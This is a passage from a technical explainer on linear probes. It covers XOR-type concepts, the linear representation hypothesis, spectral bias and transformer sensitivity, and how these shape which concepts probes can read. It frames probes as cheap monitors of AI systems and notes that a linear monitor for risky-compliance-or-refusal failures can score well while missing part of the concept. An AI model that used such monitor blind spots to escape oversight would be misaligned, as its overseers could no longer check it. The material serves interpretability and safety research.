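# How neural network architecture affects which concepts linear probes can read

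## What does it mean for a linear probe to read a concept?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activity to detect a concept, such as whether a photograph shows a lion, a sentence is in the past tense, or a statement is false. Researchers keep the network fixed. Probes are attractive for monitoring AI systems because they take little compute and examine a model's internal activity rather than its output. If a probe predicts the concept well on new inputs, the network's activity encodes the concept in a form that a weighted sum can detect. A probe can only detect concepts encoded this way, and whether a network does so may depend on its architecture as well as its training data.

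### Layers, activations and architecture

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and passes the new list on. A layer's activation is the list it produces for one input. Its representation is the pattern of activations that encodes the network's inputs at that layer.

An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. Each position in the list is called a neuron. In their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) explain that neurons mostly don't stand for one concept each, because many respond to unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. So researchers look for concepts in directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons.

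In many modern networks, a layer adds something to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, turning $x$ into $x + r(x)$. Transformers, the design behind current language models, work this way. Their running sum is called the residual stream, and what an early layer adds to it stays available to later layers unless another layer cancels it.

A neural network's architecture is the design that engineers fix before training: the number of layers, the connections between parts, and the operations they perform. Training then adjusts the weights within that design. The training data never fully determine the result, so a learner also needs an inductive bias, which is a tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. For example, infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a graph, and a learner might always return the smoothest one. An image network that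 slides one small filter across the whole picture has an inductive bias even before training, because it responds to an edge the same way wherever the edge appears. Inductive bias can also come from the training algorithm or the starting weights, so a tendency found in a trained network does not necessarily come from its architecture.

### How a probe works

For a yes-or-no concept, the usual linear probe is a logistic regression on the activation $h$:

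$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in the activation, $b$ is an offset, and $p$ is the probability that the probe assigns to "yes". The probe switches from no to yes where $w \cdot h + b = 0$, a flat surface (a hyperplane) that cuts the activation space in two. If some hyperplane puts all the yes cases on one side and all the no cases on the other, the two classes are linearly separable. *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) credits Minsky and Papert with pointing out that a single-layer network can classify only such classes without error.

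The name comes from Alain and Bengio (2016). In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, they studied image classifiers with the multiclass version, $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$, and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the idea in language research to two groups who in 2015 trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

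To train a probe, a researcher runs inputs with known labels through the network, records the activations at one layer, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The network itself does not change. Alain and Bengio note that the fitting problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. A probe can still overfit. Some early layers of the image network Inception v3 output a few million numbers per picture, so Alain and Bengio had to give their probes a random subset of them.

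Researchers judge a probe by its score on inputs it did not train on. Accuracy is the fraction it classifies correctly, which can mislead when the concept is rare. For example, if one statement in a hundred is false, a probe for false statements that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Many papers therefore report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen input without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

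Alain and Bengio's best-known measurement used ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Probes on the raw pixels got 99% of the test images wrong. The error was 94% after the first residual block, 77% halfway through the network, and 31% after the last block, and it rarely rose from one probe to the next. Training directly pushed only the final layer to make the categories linearly separable, and the steady improvement across the earlier layers was a by-product.

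### Absent, entangled, readable

The probes got better with depth even though a layer cannot add information about the input. It can only keep or lose what the previous layer passed on, which is known as the data processing inequality. Alain and Bengio explain the improvement by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same image file as hexadecimal code. The printout holds at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone escape the lion.

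A concept can be absent from a representation, entangled in it, or linearly readable from it. It is absent if the activations do not contain the information, in which case no decoder can recover it. It is entangled if the information is there but only a nonlinear decoder can extract it. It is linearly readable if a linear probe can predict it well on new inputs. A bad probe score alone does not show whether a concept is absent or entangled. In the early literature that Belinkov surveys, researchers sometimes concluded that a property was missing and sometimes only that it was not stored in a usable way.

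The smallest example of an entangled concept is XOR, "exactly one of the two". Take two input bits $a$ and $b$, and suppose that the representation consists of just these two numbers. A linear probe computes a score $s(a,b) = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ and answers yes if it is positive. To get XOR right it needs positive scores for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and scores of zero or less for $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. But for any choice of weights

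$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = w_1 + w_2 + 2c = s(1,0) + s(0,1),$$

and this one number would have to be positive and not positive at once. At least one of the four cases always comes out wrong. Three is the most a line can manage, for example with the score $a + b - 0.5$, which fails only on $(1,1)$.

An added hidden unit can compute $h = \max(0, a + b - 1)$. When $a$ and $b$ are bits, this is AND, which equals 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. With $h$ in the representation, a weighted sum is enough.

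| $a$ | $b$ | XOR | $h$ (AND) | $a + b - 2h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden unit computed $h$ from $a$ and $b$ alone, so it added no information. The representation already contained the XOR of $a$ and $b$, and adding $h$ made it linearly readable.

A line can get three of the four cases right on the original two bits, but a probe fitted in the ordinary way does worse. If the four cases are equally common, neither bit on its own correlates with the answer, so logistic regression gives both a weight of zero. Every line has an AUROC of 0.5, even one that gets three cases right. Adding dimensions doesn't help if they are linear functions of the two bits. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) embedded two bits at random in a 64-dimensional space and trained probes to predict whether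 the bits were equal, which is XOR with the answers swapped. A linear probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.501, while a quadratic probe, which can also multiply pairs of activations, reached 1.000.

XOR-type concepts come up in safety work. A language model can fail by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, and a label that covers both failures is an XOR-type combination of "the request is risky" and "the model refused". Lee and Kondor built this label from two scores, one for the risk of the prompt and one for refusal in the response. A linear classifier on the two scores had an AUROC of 0.906, and adding their product as an input raised it to 0.976. The linear figure is far above the 0.5 of the pure XOR case, probably because the four combinations were not equally common in the data. A linear monitor can therefore score well on this kind of concept and still miss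 part of it.

The border between entangled and readable concepts is not perfectly sharp, because some linearly readable concepts are easier to read than others. *Compressed Computation* (2025) examines a toy network in which separate weighted sums can recover a plain input $v_1$ and the XOR of $v_1$ with a second input. The largest weight is 4 in the sum for $v_1$ and about 13 in the sum for the XOR. Researchers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, which would favour the plain input.

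### The linear representation hypothesis

The XOR example is invented, so it doesn't show how real networks store what they learn. The standard conjecture is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized this form of it. Under this hypothesis, each feature has a direction, and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's value. The features can be complicated functions of the input, and only the step from features to activations is linear. Whether a representation counts as linear therefore depends on what one counts as a feature. In the two-bit example, for instance, $a$ and $b$ have directions but XOR does not, so the representation is linear only if XOR isn't counted as a feature.

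That formulation doesn't say how many of a network's features have directions. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form, in which some or many of the features a network uses have directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all of them do. Smith thought the weak form was well supported and the strong form speculative, and has since written that the essay should have been more confident that the strong form is wrong. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. Known counterexamples include the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The hypothesis therefore doesn't guarantee that the particular concept someone wants to probe for has a direction.

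Even a concept that has its own direction may not be linearly readable. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate these two properties, which earlier work had often treated as one, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They write the activation as $\sum_j z_j a_j$, where $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is its direction. A linear probe for feature $i$ is a vector $b_i$ whose dot product with the activation should be close to $z_i$. But the dot product also includes a term $z_j \langle b_i, a_j \rangle$ for every other feature that is present, and when a layer stores more features than it has neurons, these interference terms cannot all be zero.

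How bad this gets depends on how many features are present at once. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are present, a classical result is that a nonlinear decoder can recover all of them from about $k \log(m/k)$ neurons. Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes need on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log(m/k)$. Doubling $k$ therefore roughly doubles the number of neurons a nonlinear decoder needs, but nearly quadruples the number linear probes need. So if a layer has too few neurons for the features present, linear probes can fail on some features even when every feature has a direction.

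The weak form has a different problem, since hardly anything could refute it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out that any counterexample can be dismissed afterwards as not one of the "some" features the claim covers. They propose that each claim should name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. The claim can then be tested, because the feature counts as linearly represented at that layer if some weights and offset bring the average error over the dataset below a stated tolerance.

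How well a concept can be read linearly depends on the choice of feature, layer, dataset and model. In a small transformer trained on move records of the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62 to 75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead had to tell whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The two features differ by an XOR with whose turn it is, so a researcher who had tried only colours might have concluded that the network stored the board nonlinearly. The layer matters because some probes, such as those for sentiment, tend to do best in the middle of a language model and worse towards the end. The dataset matters too. One set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test by vector arithmetic, but under 30% in a larger test. Finally, a result for one model may not hold for another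 with different training data or a different architecture.

Lee and colleagues also stress that a feature can be decodable from a representation without the network using it. "Linearly readable" refers only to decodability. A probe score can't show that the network uses the feature, because that requires intervening on the activations.

### From architecture to probe

Architecture affects what a probe can read only if three conditions hold. The architecture must favour some functions over others during learning. This bias must affect the representation at the probed layer, not just the network's final outputs. The representation must also limit what the probe can do.

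The XOR example proves the limit on the probe arithmetically. It is also well documented that architectures favour some functions. For example, networks tend to learn slowly varying functions first, which is known as spectral bias. It is much harder to show that such a preference leads to a particular layout of the activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* raises the possibility that the many linear operations in a network bias it toward linear representations. The ResNet-50 measurements cannot settle whether the architecture has this effect, because training also rewarded a linearly separable final layer.

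Alain and Bengio put probes on a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training, when its weights were random. Probes on the raw image had an error of about 8%. Passing the image through the random layers reduced this to 2%, with the largest drop at the first nonlinear step. So an architecture can change what probes can read even without training. However, the task was easy, and results from random features are weak evidence about which concepts will be easiest to read in a trained network.

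Lee and Kondor proved that if two networks have final layers of the same width and give identical output scores on every input, then under mild conditions their final activations differ only by an invertible linear map. A linear probe can absorb this map into its weights, so it would read exactly the same concepts in both networks' final layers, however different their architectures. Architecture can therefore affect what a probe reads at the final layer only if it also changes the outputs. The theorem does not apply to earlier layers, and linear probes on language models tend to work best in the middle layers, according to the survey by Lee and colleagues.

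## What kinds of function do neural networks learn first?

Neural networks tend to learn functions that change slowly with the input before those that change quickly. This tendency, called spectral bias, is the best documented of the inductive biases that might affect what a probe can read. Researchers have measured it on curves and images, and have found a closely related bias on bit strings. They can derive spectral bias exactly for one idealised kind of network.

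### Low frequencies first

Almost any function of a single number is a sum of sine waves. A wave's frequency is the number of times it rises and falls over a fixed stretch of input, so $\sin(2x)$ has twice the frequency of $\sin(x)$. If a function is made mostly of low-frequency waves, a small change in the input changes the output only a little, and high-frequency waves add fine wiggles.

The same idea works for functions of many numbers, such as a classifier that takes in the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) warn in *Frequency Principle* against confusing the classifier's frequency with the picture's. A picture of a picket fence has a high image frequency because brightness changes quickly from pixel to pixel. The classifier has a high frequency if a small change in a pixel's brightness can flip its answer.

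Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues gave spectral bias its name in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018). They trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, and tracked how much of each wave it had learned. The network learned the lower frequencies first. In a second version of the experiment, the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. Fitting the highest frequency would then have reduced the squared error a hundred times as much as fitting the lowest, but the network still learned the lowest first.

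Rahaman and colleagues also shifted the trained network's weights slightly in random directions. The high-frequency parts of its output broke down at smaller shifts than the low-frequency parts did. So high frequencies need precisely tuned weights, and only a small share of the possible weight settings produce them.

Real images have too many pixels for a full Fourier transform, so Xu and colleagues used an approximation. For each image, they took a weighted average of the labels of similar images as the low-frequency part of the target, and the remainder as the high-frequency part. The error on the low-frequency part fell faster in all three networks they tried: a fully connected network on handwritten digits, and a small convolutional network and the much larger VGG16 on photographs.

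Some methods that improve their answer step by step fit high frequencies before low ones. When Xu and colleagues used a neural network to solve Poisson's equation, a standard problem in physics, it got the low frequencies right first, whereas the Jacobi method, a classical iterative solver, started with the high ones.

The frequency of a concept depends on how the inputs are laid out. Rahaman and colleagues found that networks learn high frequencies more easily when the data lie on a complicated, winding curve in the input space, because a function that varies slowly across the space can still oscillate quickly along the curve. This makes it hard to assign a frequency to a concept like "this statement is false".

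### Why low frequencies come first

The standard explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). For a network with weights $\theta$ and a single output $f(x)$, the kernel is

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ lists how much a slight increase in each weight would change the output for input $x$. $K(x,x')$ is large if the weight changes that raise the output for $x'$ also raise it for $x$, which usually happens when the two inputs are similar.

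Suppose the network trains on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with targets $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and let $r_i = f(x_i) - y_i$ be the error on input $i$. Gradient descent on the squared error $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$, with very small steps and learning rate $\eta$, moves the weights at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta \sum_i r_i \nabla_\theta f(x_i).$$

By the chain rule, the output for $x_j$ changes at the rate $\nabla_\theta f(x_j) \cdot \frac{d\theta}{dt}$. The target is constant, so the error changes at the same rate:

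$$\frac{dr_j}{dt} = -\eta \sum_i K(x_j, x_i)\, r_i.$$

In matrix form this is $\frac{dr}{dt} = -\eta K r$. The matrix $K$ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so the error vector splits into perpendicular components, or modes, one for each eigenvector. If $K$ stays the same throughout training, each mode shrinks independently of the others. The error $c_k$ in the mode with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is

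$$c_k(t) = c_k(0)\, e^{-\eta \lambda_k t}.$$

Reducing this error to 1% of its initial value takes a time of $\ln(100)/(\eta\lambda_k)$, or about $4.6/(\eta\lambda_k)$. That is $4.6/\eta$ for a mode with eigenvalue 1 and $460/\eta$ for a mode with eigenvalue 0.01. When the error in the fast mode has fallen to 1% of its initial value, the error in the slow mode is still about 95% of its initial value.

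Two training inputs are enough to show why the slow modes are the high-frequency ones. Suppose the inputs are very similar and their kernel matrix is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.505 & 0.495 \\ 0.495 & 0.505 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1, for the eigenvector $(1,1)$, and 0.01, for $(1,-1)$. The $(1,1)$ mode is the error the two inputs share, and the $(1,-1)$ mode is the difference between their errors. So the network learns the average of the two labels a hundred times faster than the difference between them. An update that raises the output for one input raises it almost as much for the other. This helps if both outputs need to rise, but if one needs to rise and the other to fall, the updates nearly cancel. High-frequency functions take different values at nearby inputs, so the network learns them slowly.

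How slowly a network learns high frequencies depends on its architecture, including its activation function, the nonlinear function that a layer applies to its weighted sums. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the eigenvalues fall as a power of the frequency if the activation function is the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$. If it is perfectly smooth, they fall exponentially, and high frequencies can take prohibitively long to learn.

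The derivation assumes that $K$ never changes. *On the eigenvector bias of Fourier feature networks* (2020) explains that this holds in the limit of infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. Rahaman's and Xu's networks had ordinary widths and step sizes, so low frequencies still come first when the assumption fails, though not necessarily at the rates in the formula.

The infinite-width assumption is a bigger problem for anyone interested in probes, because the formula is exact only in that limit. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (Dolean, 2026) compares the limit to a network whose inner weights stay frozen at their random starting values. Training such a network builds no new representation, so a probe would find nothing in the hidden layers that wasn't there before training.

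Dolean also showed that the order of learning depends on the loss as well as the architecture. Multiplying each ReLU unit by a window that restricts it to one part of the input range removed most of the spectral bias in ordinary regression. The fastest mode had been learning 190,000 times as fast as the slowest, and the windows cut this ratio to 4.5. But when the loss was based on errors in the function's slope, modes in the same design still learned at widely different speeds, with high frequencies first instead of low ones.

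### Frequency for strings of bits

Language models read discrete tokens, and there are no sine waves over discrete tokens. Theorists study the simplest discrete case, strings of $n$ bits, where parities replace the waves. If each bit $x_i$ is written as $+1$ for on and $-1$ for off, every function of the string has exactly one expansion of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{P} \lambda_P \prod_{i \in P} x_i,$$

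where $P$ runs over all sets of positions. Each product is a parity: it is $+1$ if an even number of the bits in $P$ are off, and $-1$ if an odd number are. The number of bits in $P$ is the degree of the term, and it corresponds to frequency. A term of degree 1 changes only when one particular bit flips, while the term of degree $n$ changes whenever any bit flips.

Sensitivity is a related measure. A function's sensitivity at a given string is the number of single-bit flips that would change its output, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings. For functions with outputs $+1$ and $-1$, the squared coefficients $\lambda_P^2$ sum to 1, and the average sensitivity equals $\sum_P \lambda_P^2 |P|$, which is the average degree of the function's terms, weighted by their squared coefficients.

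The AND of two bits is $\frac{1}{2}(-1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2)$, which has an average sensitivity of 1. XOR is $-x_1x_2$, with an average sensitivity of 2. A linear probe on the raw bits can use only the constant and the terms of degree 1, which AND has and XOR lacks. This is why logistic regression gave both bits a weight of zero for XOR in the earlier example.

| Function of $n$ bits | Output | Average sensitivity |
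|---|---|---|
| FIRST | the first bit | 1 |
| Sparse parity | parity of $k$ chosen bits | $k$ |
| MAJORITY | whether most bits are on | grows like $\sqrt{n}$ |
| Random function | a coin flip for each string | about $n/2$ |
| PARITY | parity of all the bits | $n$ |

PARITY has the highest possible average sensitivity, so it should be especially hard for a learner biased towards low frequencies to learn. Xu and colleagues proposed that this is why ordinary networks generalise badly on PARITY.

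### Transformers and LSTMs

If architecture matters, some designs should favour insensitive functions more strongly than others. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a running state.

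Before training, most transformers with weights drawn from a wide range computed functions of very low sensitivity. Untrained LSTMs with weights drawn the same way computed more sensitive functions, though still less sensitive than a random function. With the smaller starting weights that people use in practice, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

Next, they trained both designs on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels until the networks had memorised every label. Sensitivity rose during training in both, but the transformers ended up with much less sensitive functions than the LSTMs. The training data didn't determine the outputs for other strings, and the two designs generalised to those strings differently.

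LSTMs and transformers also did well on different tasks. LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, but transformers struggled. An LSTM needs only one bit of memory for this task, which it flips each time it reads a 1. Transformers did better when the parity depended on only 4 of the 40 bits, which a learner had to find among 91,390 possible sets. They learned this task even when 5 to 20% of the training labels were wrong, while LSTMs memorised the training strings and did little better than chance on new ones.

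Bhattamishra and colleagues don't attribute the transformers' success on sparse parity to a bias toward low-sensitivity functions, and they report two results that go against their hypothesis. Transformers and LSTMs did about equally well on versions of these tasks with strings of varying length. On two sentiment datasets, transformers did not consistently learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs. The evidence for a difference between the two architectures therefore comes mostly from artificial data.

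### Why transformers find parity hard

Researchers have built a transformer by hand that computes parity. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains why training rarely finds such a solution. An attention head outputs a weighted average over the positions in the string. In a string of $n$ bits, flipping one bit typically shifts this average by only about $1/n$, but it always changes the parity.

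The network can magnify the small shift with layer normalisation, which divides each activation by the standard deviation of its entries. If the entries are almost equal, their standard deviation is tiny, so dividing by it magnifies small differences. But the weights must be set very precisely, because a slight change to them spreads the entries out and removes most of the magnification.

Hahn and Rofin turned this into a theorem about random changes to the weights. Suppose a transformer computes a function with outputs $+1$ and $-1$. However small the random change, on long enough inputs the mean squared change in the output is at least about the average sensitivity divided by the input length $n$, up to a correction that shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. This bound is close to 1 for PARITY, so even a tiny change to the weights causes large errors on long strings, while for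 MAJORITY and FIRST it goes to zero as the strings get longer. Rahaman and colleagues saw a similar effect with sine waves, where changing the weights disrupted the high frequencies first.

To test the theorem, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much small weight changes altered the output. The effect grew steadily with length for PARITY, but it was orders of magnitude smaller and barely grew for the less sensitive functions. They also tracked networks learning the parity of 25 bits, and found that the error fell to zero exactly when small weight changes began to alter the output strongly.

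The difficulty disappears if the transformer can write down intermediate results. It can then output the running parity after every bit, so each step depends only on the next bit and the previous result. Networks trained this way stayed robust on strings of around 300 bits. So the bias makes sensitive functions hard for a transformer to compute in one pass, but doesn't rule them out.

The theorem covers transformers in which every position can attend to every other. Most current language models are decoders, in which a position can attend only to earlier ones, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether decoders have the same limits. Hahn and Rofin also analyse which solutions are fragile, not how training proceeds.

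Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, studied what share of all possible weight settings compute a given function. They counted the strings on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged, rather than averaging the sensitivity. They proved that almost every transformer with $L$ layers and activations of $D$ numbers has at least $N^{(D-1)/(2L)-5}$ such strings of length $N$, for large enough $N$. PARITY has none, so the weight settings that compute it at every length have zero volume, just as a line has zero area.

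FIRST has no such strings either, because flipping the first bit always changes the output. So although FIRST has an average sensitivity of only 1, the theorem puts it in the same class as PARITY. Kövér and colleagues call both functions "provably unlearnable" for long enough inputs, but their transformers learned FIRST reliably at moderate lengths.

$N$ may have to be very large for the theorem to apply. With $D = 4096$ and $L = 32$, the dimensions of the language model LLaMA 7B, the theorem gives about $N^{59}$ strings. That is more than the total number of strings, $2^N$, until $N$ passes about 530, so the guarantee can't begin before then. The theorem is also about random weights, not trained ones. Kövér and colleagues found that the trained networks still tended towards low sensitivity, which suggests that the bias survives training.

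### Is sensitivity the right measure?

FIRST shows that average sensitivity can miss what makes a function hard in theory. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, raise two other objections: average sensitivity doesn't extend naturally from bits to real numbers, and it is a poor guide to how few inputs matter to a real language model. They measured how strongly each token influenced the output of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B on texts of 256 tokens, and found that only 5 to 10 tokens had a large influence. A standard theorem based on average sensitivity allowed for up to 1,024, more than the texts contained.

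Their alternative, noise stability, measures how well the output survives noise in all the inputs at once. For bits, take a random string $X$ and make a copy $Y$ that keeps each bit with probability $\rho$ and otherwise replaces it with a coin flip. The noise stability is the average of $f(X)f(Y)$, which works out to

$$\text{Stab}_\rho(f) = \sum_P \rho^{|P|} \lambda_P^2.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, the parity of one bit has a noise stability of 0.9, the parity of four bits 0.66, and the parity of forty bits about 0.015. For real-valued inputs, Haris and colleagues use Gaussian noise, and the same formula holds with polynomials in place of parities.

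They used both measures to bound how much of each model's output comes from terms of degree 15 or more. Noise stability gave the tighter bound for all four models they tried. Using it instead of the other measure lowered the bound from 0.19 to 0.02 for RoBERTa and from 0.04 to 0.02 for BERT. This is a good reason to prefer noise stability for describing trained models. It is less useful for explaining why transformers favour simple functions, because Haris and colleagues' theory leaves out layer normalisation, which Hahn and Rofin's explanation depends on.

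### The bias depends on the design

Results from trained networks reflect both the architecture and gradient descent. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues isolated the architecture's effect in *Neural Redshift* (2024) by studying networks with random weights. They fed each network a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the pattern of outputs, for example by its average frequency or by how well it compresses.

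Almost all ReLU networks with random weights computed simple, low-frequency functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, complexity rose steeply as the weights grew or the network got deeper. A bias toward simple functions is therefore not a property of neural networks in general. Teney and colleagues built an architecture with no bias toward low frequencies. With random weights, it computed functions that looked like white noise, and it was practically useless for learning.

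Other components also affect complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input, kept complexity low at any depth because they let the signal bypass the nonlinear steps. Layer normalisation made complexity independent of the size of the weights. Multiplying parts of the representation with each other, as attention does, raised complexity. Layer width had no effect. Some of a transformer's components lower complexity and others raise it. In an untrained GPT-2, switching the activation function to ReLU made the generated text more repetitive, while switching it to tanh or sine made the text less repetitive.

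Teney and colleagues found that layer normalisation biases networks with typical weights towards simple functions. This is consistent with Hahn and Rofin's finding that transformers need layer normalisation to compute parity, because their result concerns what a network can do with very precisely chosen weights.

The differences between designs persisted after training. Teney and colleagues trained small networks to decide whether the sum of a list of integers leaves a remainder of at most $M/2$ when divided by $M$. This function has a higher frequency when $M$ is smaller. ReLU networks fit the training data for $M = 10$, 7 and 4, but generalised to new inputs only for $M = 10$. Some networks with other activation functions generalised in all three cases when the input to the activation function was multiplied by a suitable constant. The best constant was larger for the higher-frequency tasks.

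The same constant affected which of two features a network used. Teney and colleagues showed networks pictures of handwritten digits next to a coloured band, with training labels that could be predicted from either the digit or the colour. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, networks with a small constant relied on the colour, which was the simpler feature. Accuracy on the digit was highest with a medium constant and fell with larger ones. So changing a network's design can change which concept its answers depend on, even when the data stay the same. Frequency doesn't fully explain these preferences. Image networks also favour some directions of variation in the input over others, and some activation functions failed on the arithmetic task even with a well-chosen constant.

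A bias towards simple functions isn't always an advantage. In the follow-up *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for the best activation function for each of several tasks. For image classification, they found one nearly identical to ReLU. For several other tasks, they found functions that favoured more complexity and performed better.

### From outputs to hidden layers

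All of these experiments and theorems are about the function from a network's inputs to its outputs. A probe reads a hidden layer, and networks with very different hidden layers can compute the same function. For example, two networks could both output the bit $a$, while one has a hidden layer containing only $a$ and $b$ and the other has a hidden layer that also contains their AND. Their outputs would have the same degree, sensitivity and noise stability, but a linear probe could read the XOR of $a$ and $b$ only from the hidden layer that contains the AND.

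Networks are also rarely trained to compute the concept that a probe looks for. A language model learns to predict text, and whether a statement is false is at most one of the features it uses to do so. Spectral bias would affect probes only if it acted on such features inside the network, for instance by making simple features account for more of the variation in the activations.

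## Does a bias in learning become a bias in what a probe can read?

Neural networks tend to represent simple features more strongly than complex ones, even after learning both perfectly. A linear probe can still read a weakly represented feature, but it needs more labelled examples and larger weights, which make it more sensitive to noise. This bias toward simple features looks like spectral bias carried over into the hidden layers. Researchers have proved such a link only in special cases, and most of the evidence comes from experiments on small networks.

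### Why weak features are harder to read

A feature's variance share is the fraction of the variation in a layer's activations that the feature's value accounts for. A short calculation shows how it affects a probe. Let $h(x)$ be the activation for input $x$ minus the average activation. Principal component analysis rewrites it as

$$h(x) = \sum_k \sqrt{\lambda_k}\,\phi_k(x)\,u_k.$$

The $u_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Each $\phi_k$ is a function of the input with mean 0 and variance 1, and different $\phi_k$ are uncorrelated. The variance of the activations along $u_k$ is therefore $\lambda_k$, and the variance share of $\phi_k$ is $\lambda_k$ divided by the sum of all the $\lambda$s.

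A probe with weights $w$ computes

$$w \cdot h(x) = \sum_k \sqrt{\lambda_k}\,(w \cdot u_k)\,\phi_k(x).$$

To make this equal to a target $f = \sum_k a_k \phi_k$, the probe needs $w \cdot u_k = a_k/\sqrt{\lambda_k}$. The squared length of its weight vector is then

$$\|w\|^2 = \sum_k \frac{a_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

Suppose the total variance is 1, and one feature accounts for 50% of it and another for 5%. A probe that reads the first feature has a squared length of $1/0.5 = 2$, and one that reads the second has a squared length of $1/0.05 = 20$.

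Larger weights amplify noise. If the activations also contain Gaussian noise with variance 0.02 in every direction, the noise in the probe's score has variance $0.02\,\|w\|^2$, which is 0.04 for the strong feature and 0.4 for the weak one. Without noise, both probes would be perfect. With this noise, and features that are $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, the probe for the strong feature makes fewer than one error in a million, while the probe for the weak feature is wrong 5.7% of the time.

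A weak feature also takes more labels to learn. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) worked out how many in *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias*, a theory of how one neuron learns to read the activity of others. Their readout is a linear probe that minimises squared error on $P$ labelled examples, with or without a penalty on large weights. On average, it learns only a fraction

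$$\frac{\lambda_k P}{\lambda_k P + \kappa}$$

of the correct coefficient for $\phi_k$, where $\kappa$ is the same for every $k$ and shrinks as $P$ grows. If the fraction is one half for a feature with a 5% share, it is 91% for a feature with a 50% share. The weaker feature can need up to ten times as many labels to reach the same fraction.

A coefficient that is too small doesn't by itself change how a probe ranks inputs, so it doesn't necessarily lower the AUROC. But with few labels, a probe also fits chance correlations between the labels and the strong features, and these can outweigh the weak feature's signal.

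Bordelon and Pehlevan simulated two sets of neurons that encoded the same angle, one with responses that varied slowly with the angle and one with responses that varied rapidly. With 120 labelled examples, a linear readout learned a slowly varying target perfectly from either set. With 12 examples, it learned this target well only from the slowly varying set. For a rapidly varying target, 12 examples were enough only with the rapidly varying set. How easily a target can be read depends on which functions account for most of the variance in the representation, so slowly varying targets are not always easier to read.

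### From learning speed to variance share

Spectral bias would affect probes if the features a network learns fastest also ended up with the largest $\lambda_k$. These $\lambda_k$ are eigenvalues of the kernel $h(x) \cdot h(x')$, which compares activations, whereas the speed of learning depends on the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel, which compares gradients.

*A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019) compares the two kernels for fully connected networks with random weights and infinitely wide layers, using activations from the last hidden layer. For random $d$-bit inputs, the modes of both kernels are the parities, and the eigenvalue of a parity depends only on its degree $k$. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) notes that the parities are the modes of any kernel whose value stays the same when both inputs are rotated together.

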